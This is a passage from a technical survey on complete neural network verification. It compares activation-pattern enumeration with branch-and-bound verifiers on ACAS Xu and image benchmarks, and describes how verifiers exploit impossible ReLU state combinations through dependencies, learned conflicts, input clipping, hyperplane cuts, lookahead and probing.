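Enumeration takes the same time for both properties because it visits every pattern either way. That time grows roughly in proportion to the number of patterns. On property 1, enumeration processed about 3,100 to 4,700 patterns per second for the six networks whose counts on this box appear earlier (39,835 to 484,555).

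Neurify's time depends heavily on the property. Property 1 is violated if the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds 1,500. On network 1-1 that score never reaches 1, so even a very loose relaxation is enough to prove the property holds. Most networks violate property 2, so the few that satisfy it probably do so by a much smaller margin.

Neurify was faster on all 45 networks for property 1. It finished 17 of them in under a second, while enumeration took 10 to 95 seconds on the same networks. Bak and colleagues call the property strange because only the relative sizes of the scores determine which advisory the system gives.

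On property 2, enumeration was faster than Neurify for 11 of the 45 networks, including seven on which Neurify reached the ten-minute limit. Nine of the 11 violate the property, so enumeration could stop at the first counterexample, and it may have been faster partly because its search order happened to reach one early. On most of the other networks that violate the property, Neurify found a counterexample in about a tenth of a second.

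Networks 3-3 and 4-2 are better evidence for enumeration, because enumeration had to finish the whole search on them. Some cases of property 3, which has much smaller pattern counts, also favor enumeration. For example, network 3-6 satisfies the property, and enumeration proved this in one second, while Neurify took 151 seconds.

A low pattern count and a tight relaxation often occur together, though. Bak and colleagues also tried enclosing all the outputs in a single set, without splitting. This proved 68 of the 180 cases in properties 1 to 4, and enumeration was also quick on those cases. The largest difference was 3.1 seconds for enumeration against 1.2 seconds for the single set. Small boxes with few unstable neurons would explain both results.

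Even for enumeration, the pattern count predicts time only for a particular program. On network 3-3 and property 9, the new program and the older NNV explored the same number of paths, but the first took 88 seconds and the second three and a half hours. Neurify took 393 seconds. If Bak and colleagues had tested only the older program, they would have concluded that enumeration was the slower approach. (All these times are from 2020, so the comparisons are more informative than the absolute speeds.)

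### A network with 500 ReLUs can be harder than one with 100,000

For image networks, the number of ReLUs is no better a guide. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, on the first 100 images of each dataset with different time limits. The upper bound in the table is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack found no counterexample:

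| Network | ReLUs | Verified, 10 s limit | Verified, 2,000 s limit | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 33% | 40% | 90% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 35% | 37% | 91% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 41% | 44% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 34% | 42% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 107,496 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the smallest network, running 200 times as long settled only seven more images and left half of the images undecided. One would expect this if most branches of the search tree need further splits. Each extra level doubles the number of subproblems, so solving 200 times as many subproblems adds fewer than eight levels.

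The ResNet has 215 times as many ReLUs, but the verifier settled every image in about two seconds on average. The input box was also larger, since each pixel could change by 8/255, compared with 2/255 for CNN-B-Adv. Verification was fast because the ResNet was trained to be easy to verify, but that training lowered its accuracy to 29%.

Other complete verifiers also performed poorly on the 500-ReLU network. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, Marabou verified 28% of the images, the full 0-or-1 encoding verified 40%, and nnenum, a later version of the ACAS Xu enumeration tool, verified 49%.

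A different method did much better on the same network and images. Liao and colleagues first ran α,β-CROWN for ten seconds. For the images still undecided, they went through the layers in order and solved small optimization problems to tighten each neuron's bounds, encoding only a few of the earlier ReLUs exactly and relaxing the rest. They used at least 48 exact ReLUs for each neuron in the second layer, 21 in the third, 11 in the fourth and 6 in the fifth, and at least 14 for the output. They chose these ReLUs by solving one linear program and estimating how much each ReLU's relaxation error affected the bound they wanted to improve.

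This left 13% of the images undecided instead of 50%, and the average time per image fell from 1,026 seconds to 46. Each box had the same patterns for both methods. The new method can't settle every problem, because it never makes all the ReLUs exact, but on these images that mattered less than getting good bounds throughout the network.

Liao and colleagues also measured how the time grows with the number of exact ReLUs. For one image, they bounded the neurons in the third layer of the 500-ReLU network and varied how many ReLUs in the first two layers were exact:

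| Exact ReLUs | Possible combinations | Time | Average width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
| 29 | about 537 million | 373 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (the maximum) | 8.3 × 10^34 | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

Going from 20 exact ReLUs to 29 multiplies the number of combinations by 512 but the solving time by only about nine. Going from 29 to all 116 multiplies the number of combinations by about 10^26, and the time again by only about nine. The solver clearly checks only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

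Treating the first 29 of the 116 neurons exactly achieves 88% of the total reduction in width, in about a ninth of the time it takes to treat all 116. A pattern count does not reflect that some unstable neurons affect any particular bound far more than others.

### How many subproblems verifiers examine

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, published the number of subproblems their verifier visited. They compared standard branch and bound with a version that adds constraints to rule out some combinations of neuron states. The averages below cover problems that the verifier solved but that required branching:

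| Benchmark | Standard branch and bound | With added constraints |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 3,145 | 2,858 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 | 9,903 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 | 10,060 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 | 12,783 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,886 | 1,216 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 907 | 874 |

These numbers are tiny compared with 2^n for any realistic number n of unstable neurons. The largest average, 63,810, is about the size of a full binary tree with 15 splits on every path. CNN-B-Adv has 16,634 ReLUs, so its trees contained about one subproblem per ReLU.

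They are probably also far below the pattern counts, although nobody has counted the patterns in these boxes. If just 40 neurons can switch independently, a box contains more than a trillion patterns.

But the averages include only verified images. A problem that would need a million subproblems may exceed the time limit (200 seconds for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks) and be left out of the table. On CNN-B-Adv, standard branch and bound verified 47.5% of the images, when at most 65% could be verified.

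Leaving out the failures can also make a better method look worse. On CNN-A-Mix-4, adding the constraints raised the share of images verified from 51% to 56%, but the average number of subproblems also rose from 1,566 to 10,060, probably because the additional images were hard. Comparing average tree sizes is reliable only when both methods solve the same problems.

The number of subproblems does not determine the time either, because some networks take longer to bound than others. On Tiny ImageNet, standard branch and bound took an average of 29 seconds over all the problems it verified, including easy ones. If the problems that required branching took at least that long, their 907 subproblems took an average of at least about 0.03 seconds each, including set-up time. On CIFAR-10's CNN-A-Adv, 63,810 subproblems took at most 200 seconds, an average of at most about 0.003 seconds each.

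*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* reports that, on the same problems, constraints relating several neurons to one another reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and a branching rule designed for those constraints typically reduced it by a further factor of 10 to 100. Neither change altered the network or the box, so the pattern count stayed the same.

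The effect on average time was much smaller. On the ResNet6-A network, the tighter constraints raised the share of verified images from 42% to 47% and cut the average time from 247 seconds to 213. The new branching rule brought these figures to 51% and 186 seconds. Each subproblem took longer to bound, and the images that still reached the time limit kept the average high. On some of the harder problems, the version without either improvement took up to 33 times as long.

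The same experiments included ResNet6-B, which has the same architecture as ResNet6-A but was trained with stronger regularization. Without branching, the basic relaxation verified 58% of the images on ResNet6-B, where the upper bound was 71%, and 30% on ResNet6-A, where the upper bound was 75%. Although the two networks have the same number of ReLUs, a single subproblem was enough for about four fifths of the potentially verifiable images on ResNet6-B and only about two fifths on ResNet6-A.

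## How do verifiers exploit combinations that cannot occur?

A verifier can use rules about which neuron states cannot occur together to fix some neurons without splitting them and to close some branches without computing a bound. It can derive these rules from recomputed bounds, from proofs finished elsewhere in the tree, or from trial splits. Most of these methods also tighten the relaxation for combinations that do occur, and few experiments separate this effect from that of excluding impossible combinations.

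The four-neuron network from earlier sections illustrates most of the methods. Its two inputs range from −1 to 1, and its pre-activations are x₁ for neuron 1, x₂ for neuron 2, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 for neuron 3 and ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 0.5 for neuron 4. Eight of the 16 combinations occur, and four rules exclude the rest:

- If neuron 3 is on, neuron 1 is on.
- If neuron 3 is on, neuron 2 is on.
- If neuron 3 is on, neuron 4 is on.
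- If neurons 1 and 2 are both off, neuron 4 is off.

A verifier can also skip a combination that does occur, once it has proved the property there. Many papers treat verification as a search for a counterexample, so they call a combination "infeasible" if it contains no counterexample, whether or not any input produces it. Only combinations that no input produces contribute to the gap between R(B) and 2^n.

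### Implied phases

If the verifier fixes neuron 1 off, then x₁ is at most 0, so neuron 3's pre-activation is at most −0.5 and neuron 3 must be off. Such a forced state is called an implied phase. It reduces the combinations in this branch from eight to four, three of which occur. If the verifier then fixes neuron 2 off, neuron 4's pre-activation is exactly −0.5, so neuron 4 is also off. Even if the verifier had to split every remaining unstable neuron, this branch would need only three leaves, one for each pattern that occurs.

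To find implied phases, the verifier has to recompute the hidden neurons' bounds after a split. Clip-and-Verify gives an example with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons where this can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Fast verifiers therefore usually keep the hidden neurons' bounds from the start of the search and improve only the bound on the output. In the example with neurons 1 and 3, such a verifier would still treat neuron 3 as unstable after fixing neuron 1 off.

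Interval arithmetic also misses what a neuron's state implies about the inputs. If the verifier first fixes neuron 3 as on, then x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5, so both inputs must be at least 0.5 and the other three neurons must be on. But interval arithmetic starts from the original input box, where x₁ can still be −1, so it leaves those three neurons unstable and allows eight combinations, only one of which occurs.

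### Dependencies between two neurons

Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues introduced a way to compute such rules explicitly in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (2020). For two neurons in the same layer, they find the range of each neuron's pre-activation where the other's is zero. On neuron 3's switching line, x₁ = 1.5 − x₂, which is at least 0.5, so neuron 1 is on along the whole line. Where neuron 1's pre-activation is zero, neuron 3's is at most −0.5. The two lines therefore never meet in the box, and the combination "neuron 1 off, neuron 3 on" cannot occur. By the crossing rule, two lines that pass through the box without meeting inside it make three regions instead of four.

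Rules between consecutive layers come from the bounds. In one of their examples, a second-layer neuron has pre-activation ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), where z₁ lies between −1 and 2 and z₂ between −2 and 1. The pre-activation therefore has bounds −1 and 2, so the neuron is unstable. Fixing the z₂ neuron off removes the only negative term and raises the lower bound to 0, so the second-layer neuron is on. Fixing the z₂ neuron on gives no such rule, because its output can still be anything from 0 to 1.

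Each dependency excludes one of the four combinations of its two neurons, and therefore a quarter of all 2^n combinations. These quarters overlap, so in the four-neuron network the first dependency excludes four combinations, the second excludes two more and the third one more, which makes seven of the 16 in total. The eighth missing combination results from a conflict among three neurons, so no dependency between two neurons can exclude it.

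Botoeva and colleagues' verifier, Venus, passes the rules to the optimizer Gurobi as linear constraints. With the usual 0-or-1 variables, "if neuron 3 is on, neuron 1 is on" becomes

δ₃ ≤ δ₁.

Venus looks for new rules during the search, because fixing some neurons tightens the bounds on others and reveals more dependencies. A rule that relies on earlier splits includes them as conditions, so it has no effect in other parts of the tree.

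In a test of Venus on 100 MNIST images and a network with two layers of 512 neurons, adding dependencies to the basic encoding reduced the average time from 38.2 seconds to 25.8 on the images that every version solved. Tightening the relaxation of single neurons reduced it only to 36.0 seconds, but that version solved all 100 images, while the version with dependencies solved 98.

The dependencies may also help by tightening the relaxation. Before Gurobi fixes the two neurons, δ₁ and δ₃ can take fractional values, and the constraint excludes pairs such as δ₁ = 0.2 and δ₃ = 0.7. This can improve the bound for combinations that do occur. Botoeva and colleagues report times but not tree sizes, so their results do not separate the two effects. Too many constraints slow down each subproblem, and Venus worked best when it looked for dependencies at only about one in 4,000 to 7,000 of the points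 where Gurobi allowed it to.

In *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021) used the same rules to choose splits. Their verifier builds a graph of the dependencies and splits the neuron that would fix the states of the most other neurons. If a choice would force some neuron to be both on and off, the verifier discards that branch as empty.

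On a network with six layers of 256 neurons, this method verified all 25 MNIST images in an average of 606 seconds. Random splitting verified 18, with an average of 1,105 seconds. Random splitting is a weak baseline, since a rule based on improvements to the output bound might also beat it. Building the graph takes time, so the verifier does it only after Gurobi has examined a set number of subproblems, which ranges from 500 to 10,000 depending on the benchmark.

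### Conflicts as clauses and inequalities

A finished branch can also supply a rule. Suppose the verifier has fixed neuron 2 on, neuron 1 off and neuron 3 on, and finds that no input fits. It can store this conflict as a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold: neuron 2 is off, or neuron 1 is on, or neuron 3 is off. In terms of the 0-or-1 variables, the clause is (1 − δ₂) + δ₁ + (1 − δ₃) ≥ 1, which simplifies to

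δ₂ + δ₃ − δ₁ ≤ 1.

Zhou and colleagues' work on branch-and-bound inferred cuts gives a general inequality that rules out a stored combination of neuron states. The sum of the variables for the neurons that were on, minus the sum for those that were off, must be at most the number of "on" neurons minus one. Only the stored combination violates this inequality.

In this form the rule is useless for the rest of the same tree, because every other open branch differs from the finished one in at least one split and so already satisfies the rule. To make the rule useful there, the verifier has to shorten the conflict. Here neuron 2 did not contribute to the contradiction, so the verifier can drop it. That leaves δ₃ ≤ δ₁, the same constraint as before, which also applies in branches where neuron 2 is off.

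Zhou and colleagues estimate how much each split contributed to a proof and try to drop the least important ones. They also grow many shallow trees before the main search. A conflict from one of these trees can help the main search even if no splits are dropped from it, because the main search may split in a different order.

The same procedure also stores combinations that do occur. In an earlier example, the property to prove was that ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) is at most 0. Fixing the x₁ + x₂ neuron off proves the property for that half of the box, so the procedure stores a conflict that requires the neuron to be on in the rest of the search. Three of the four combinations this excludes are realized patterns, and the fourth is empty.

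These constraints exclude empty combinations, exclude combinations already proved, and tighten the relaxation for the rest. The reductions in tree size reported earlier, such as from 63,810 subproblems to 9,903 on one CIFAR-10 network, therefore combine all three effects.

### Reusing conflicts in a related problem

Some tasks require many similar proofs about one network, such as verifying boxes of different sizes to find the largest safe change to an image. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes how to reuse conflicts from one proof in the next. A conflict remains valid if the new box lies inside the old one and the new set of unsafe outputs lies inside the old set, because shrinking either one cannot create a new counterexample.

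A combination that cannot occur in one region cannot occur in any smaller region inside it, but it may occur in a larger one. For example, neuron 3 cannot be on while neuron 1 is off when the inputs range from −1 to 1. If the range is widened to −2 to 2, the input (−0.1, 1.9) produces that combination.

The method, implemented in the verifier Marabou, passes the stored clauses to a SAT solver, which decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. At each subproblem, the solver checks the neurons fixed so far against the clauses. It may find a contradiction, which closes the branch, or find that another neuron has only one possible state left.

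The tests covered three tasks: finding the largest safe box, verifying a box piece by piece, and finding a smallest set of input features that guarantees a prediction. The largest speedup was 1.9×. The paper's count of how often the conflicts helped combines closed branches with implied phases, and the conflicts can also describe realized patterns that the verifier has already proved safe. The speedup therefore doesn't measure how much time the verifier spends on empty branches.

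### Clipping the input box

When the verifier fixes neuron 3 on, it restricts the inputs to the half-space x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. Since neither input can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.5. The verifier can therefore shrink the box from [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] to [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1], a sixteenth of its original area. Neurons 1 and 2 are on throughout the new box, so this step recovers the backward implications that interval arithmetic missed.

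Zhou and colleagues call this step relaxed clipping. For a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0, it sets every coordinate except xᵢ to the end of its interval that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for the limit on xᵢ. If the resulting lower limit exceeds the upper limit, the branch is empty.

A deeper neuron's switching surface can bend, so fixing that neuron does not give an exact half-space. But the verifier already has linear functions of the input that bound the neuron's pre-activation from above and below. If the neuron is on, the upper function must be at least zero, and if it is off, the lower function must be at most zero. Either condition defines a half-space that contains every input in the branch.

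The verifier can then evaluate its stored linear bounds over the smaller box instead of deriving new ones. Since ReLU(x) ≥ x, neuron 4's pre-activation is at least x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. The minimum of this expression is −2.5 over the original box and 0.5 over the clipped one, so neuron 4 is on throughout the clipped box. In the network where a full recalculation took 10 seconds per subproblem, re-evaluating the stored bounds took 0.3 seconds.

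The clipped box still contains inputs where x₁ + x₂ is less than 1.5. Complete clipping excludes these too, by minimizing each neuron's linear bound over the part of the box that satisfies the constraint. For a single constraint, duality turns this into a problem with one unknown, β. In the example, the bound is the largest value of

−2|1 − β| − 0.5 + 1.5β

over all β ≥ 0. At β = 0, which ignores the constraint, it is −2.5. The maximum is 1, at β = 1, compared with 0.5 from relaxed clipping. If there are several constraints, Zhou and colleagues adjust one multiplier at a time. On a graphics processor, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a general linear-programming solver that stopped after ten iterations.

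The following table shows how many problems their verifier proved when it branched on neurons, with and without clipping and the branch-and-bound inferred cuts described above:

| Benchmark | Neither | Inferred cuts | Clipping | Both | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 (CIFAR-10) | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
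| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Combining the two methods solved the most problems on every benchmark. Clipping alone also cut the average time on the ResNet from 9.2 seconds to 6.1, although on Tiny ImageNet the average rose from 8.7 to 9.5. Because clipping finds empty branches, fixes neurons and tightens the bounds of neurons that remain unstable in one step, the results do not show which of these solved the additional problems.

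The paper's best-known figure, a 96% reduction in subproblems, has little to do with impossible combinations. It comes from networks with few inputs, where the verifier splits the input box instead of the neurons. The half-space in this case comes from the output. Wherever the linear lower bound on the output is already positive, the property holds, so the verifier clips off that part and continues with the rest. It is discarding inputs that exist and are safe:

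| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (control networks) | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer. Relaxed clipping removed nearly as many and reduced the time to 1,166 seconds when the verifier clipped after each split instead of before it. On lsnc, the number of subproblems fell by 96%, but the running time fell by only 27%.

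### Splitting along a neuron's own surface

Verifiers that split the input box usually cut one coordinate's interval in half. This can be inefficient if the switching surface runs diagonally. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use a two-input version of the earlier maximum network, with x and y between 0 and 1 and the output

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

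The first neuron is always on, and the second switches between on and off at the diagonal x = y. The task is again to prove that the output never exceeds 1. However often the verifier halves the intervals, the diagonal still runs through some box, where the second neuron is unstable and the upper bound stays above 1.

A single cut along the diagonal fixes the second neuron on each side and solves the problem. But the two halves are triangles, and the fast methods for computing bounds need boxes. Hjort and Rezine therefore rotate the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, then use small linear programs to find a box around each half in the new coordinates.

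In the example, the rotated box includes points outside the original square, and the upper bound over this box is still 1.5. The verifier then returns to the original coordinates but keeps the second neuron fixed, which gives a bound of exactly 1.

For a deeper neuron, the verifier has only linear bounds on the pre-activation, so it makes up to three pieces: one where the lower bound shows the neuron is on, one where the upper bound shows it is off, and a strip in between where the neuron may still switch. The verifier checks each piece with a linear program and discards it if no input satisfies all the cuts so far. Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that the search ends, because this depends on how tight the linear bounds are and how the verifier chooses its cuts.

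The verifier ReluVal halves one input interval at a time. On ACAS Xu, the tool DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5% of cases but was faster in only 11.6%, because DCut has to solve linear programs. In one of the largest reductions, DCut proved property 3 on one network with 64 leaves, while ReluVal needed about 33,000.

For property 1, Hjort and Rezine show a case where DCut's tree has 17,532 leaves and ReluVal's has 621,592. Every ACAS Xu network has at least 39,835 patterns in the box for that property, so DCut must have proved many patterns together. ReluVal's tree has more leaves than the median network has patterns (341,669). Repeated halving can cut one activation region into many pieces, so a tree of input splits can have more leaves than there are patterns even with no empty branches.

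The comparison does not isolate the effect of the diagonal cuts, because DCut also uses a different relaxation, taken from Neurify, and keeps bounds from earlier subproblems. It discards empty pieces too, but Hjort and Rezine do not report how many.

### Trying a split before making it

Lookahead means simulating several splits and comparing the results before choosing one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added this to Marabou and α,β-CROWN. For the first few levels of the tree, the method shortlists 10 or 15 neurons, simulates two levels of splits for each, and picks the neuron that leads to the most progress in both of its branches.

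The simulations can also reveal facts about neurons that the verifier does not split. The falsely unstable neuron discussed earlier has pre-activation ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − 1.5, for x₁ between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5. If the verifier simulates a split on x₁, one of the two ReLUs is zero in each half, so the upper bound is −0.5 in both. The halves cover the box, so the neuron is off throughout it. The verifier can fix the neuron as off permanently and never search its empty "on" branch.

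In Marabou, lookahead raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 on NAP, a benchmark whose properties concern large regions of input space. On NN4Sys, Marabou solved the same 80 problems with and without lookahead, but lookahead cut the average time from 127 seconds to 115. With a different branching rule, lookahead raised the number solved on NN4Sys from 82 to 94. On MNIST, its effect ranged from 11 more problems solved to three fewer.

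Davis and colleagues also ran lookahead without permanently fixing any neurons, to separate the effect of better splits from the effect of removing empty branches. On NAP, this did not change the number of solved problems, so the improvement came from better splits. On NN4Sys, the average time rose to 148 seconds, longer than without lookahead, so the entire saving there came from fixing neurons.

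Lookahead is worthwhile only for hard problems. It increased the solving time for an easy NAP problem from 0.2 seconds to 2.5, most of which was spent on simulations. On a hard NN4Sys problem, seven seconds of simulation helped reduce the total time from 538 seconds to 66.

In α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues used lookahead only to choose splits. On problems that required branching, the average speedup was 15% to 24%, depending on the benchmark. They considered it unsound to fix neurons in this verifier, because tightening one neuron's bounds can loosen another's. But a looser bound is still valid, and if each half of a split has a valid upper bound, the larger of the two holds for both halves. Follow-up work used this argument to add neuron fixing to α,β-CROWN.

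### Probing every neuron

That follow-up, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026), describes a method that fixes each unstable neuron on and then off before the search starts, quickly recomputing the bounds each time. If a trial leads to a contradiction, the neuron must have the other state. If a trial forces a second neuron into one state, the method records that implication. It also combines the bounds from each pair of trials, as in the example above.

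In the four-neuron network, fixing neuron 1 off shows that neuron 3 must be off. It follows that if neuron 3 is on, neuron 1 must be on, so a single forward calculation also gives the verifier a rule from the later neuron back to the earlier one. But fixing one neuron at a time cannot show that neurons 1 and 2 together force neuron 4 off. The verifier can learn that rule only later, as a conflict.

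A SAT solver stores all the implications and checks them at every subproblem. The implications also help shorten conflicts. For example, if the search finds that "neuron 2 on, neuron 1 off, neuron 3 on" is impossible, and a stored implication already rules out "neuron 1 off, neuron 3 on", the verifier can drop neuron 2 from the conflict without another bound calculation.

Both verifiers in the comparison already stored conflicts, so these figures show what the probing and the logical reasoning add:

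| Verifier and benchmark | Properties proved | Average subproblems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 1,724 → 795 | 142 s → 76 s |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 → 137 | 16 → 13 | 13 s → 38 s |
| Marabou, SafeNLP (text) | 242 → 266 | 3,983 → 2,309 | 43 s → 26 s |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 2,447 → 1,583 | 5.1 s → 4.3 s |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 4,434 → 2,713 | 13.3 s → 10.1 s |
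| α,β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 9,096 → 2,652 | 17.9 s → 16.1 s |
| α,β-CROWN, Tiny ImageNet | 131 → 135 | 1,684 → 1,763 | 31.0 s → 30.0 s |

On CNN-B-Adv, the number of subproblems fell by 71%, but the average time fell by only 10%. Probing took only 2% of the total time, so it does not explain the difference. Probing's share of the time was highest on MNIST, at 19%. The method also found fewer counterexamples on SafeNLP (575 instead of 596), which Davis and Wu attribute to chance changes in the search order.

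They also found that combining the trial bounds produced improvements much more often than the SAT solver closed subproblems by logic alone. On CNN-B-Adv, the solver closed an average of 88 subproblems per problem, about 2% of those it checked, while combining the trial bounds produced 721 improvements. In Marabou's ACAS Xu runs, the solver closed eight subproblems per problem, and the trials tightened 733 bounds.

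These counts do not show which component saved more work. Closing one subproblem near the top of the tree can avoid thousands below it, while many of the tighter bounds may have no effect on the output. The counts also leave out implied phases that the SAT solver found without closing a branch. On SafeNLP, the trials tightened three bounds and the solver closed fewer than two subproblems per problem, yet the average tree shrank by 42%. Davis and Wu do not report runs with individual components switched off, which would be needed to separate their effects.
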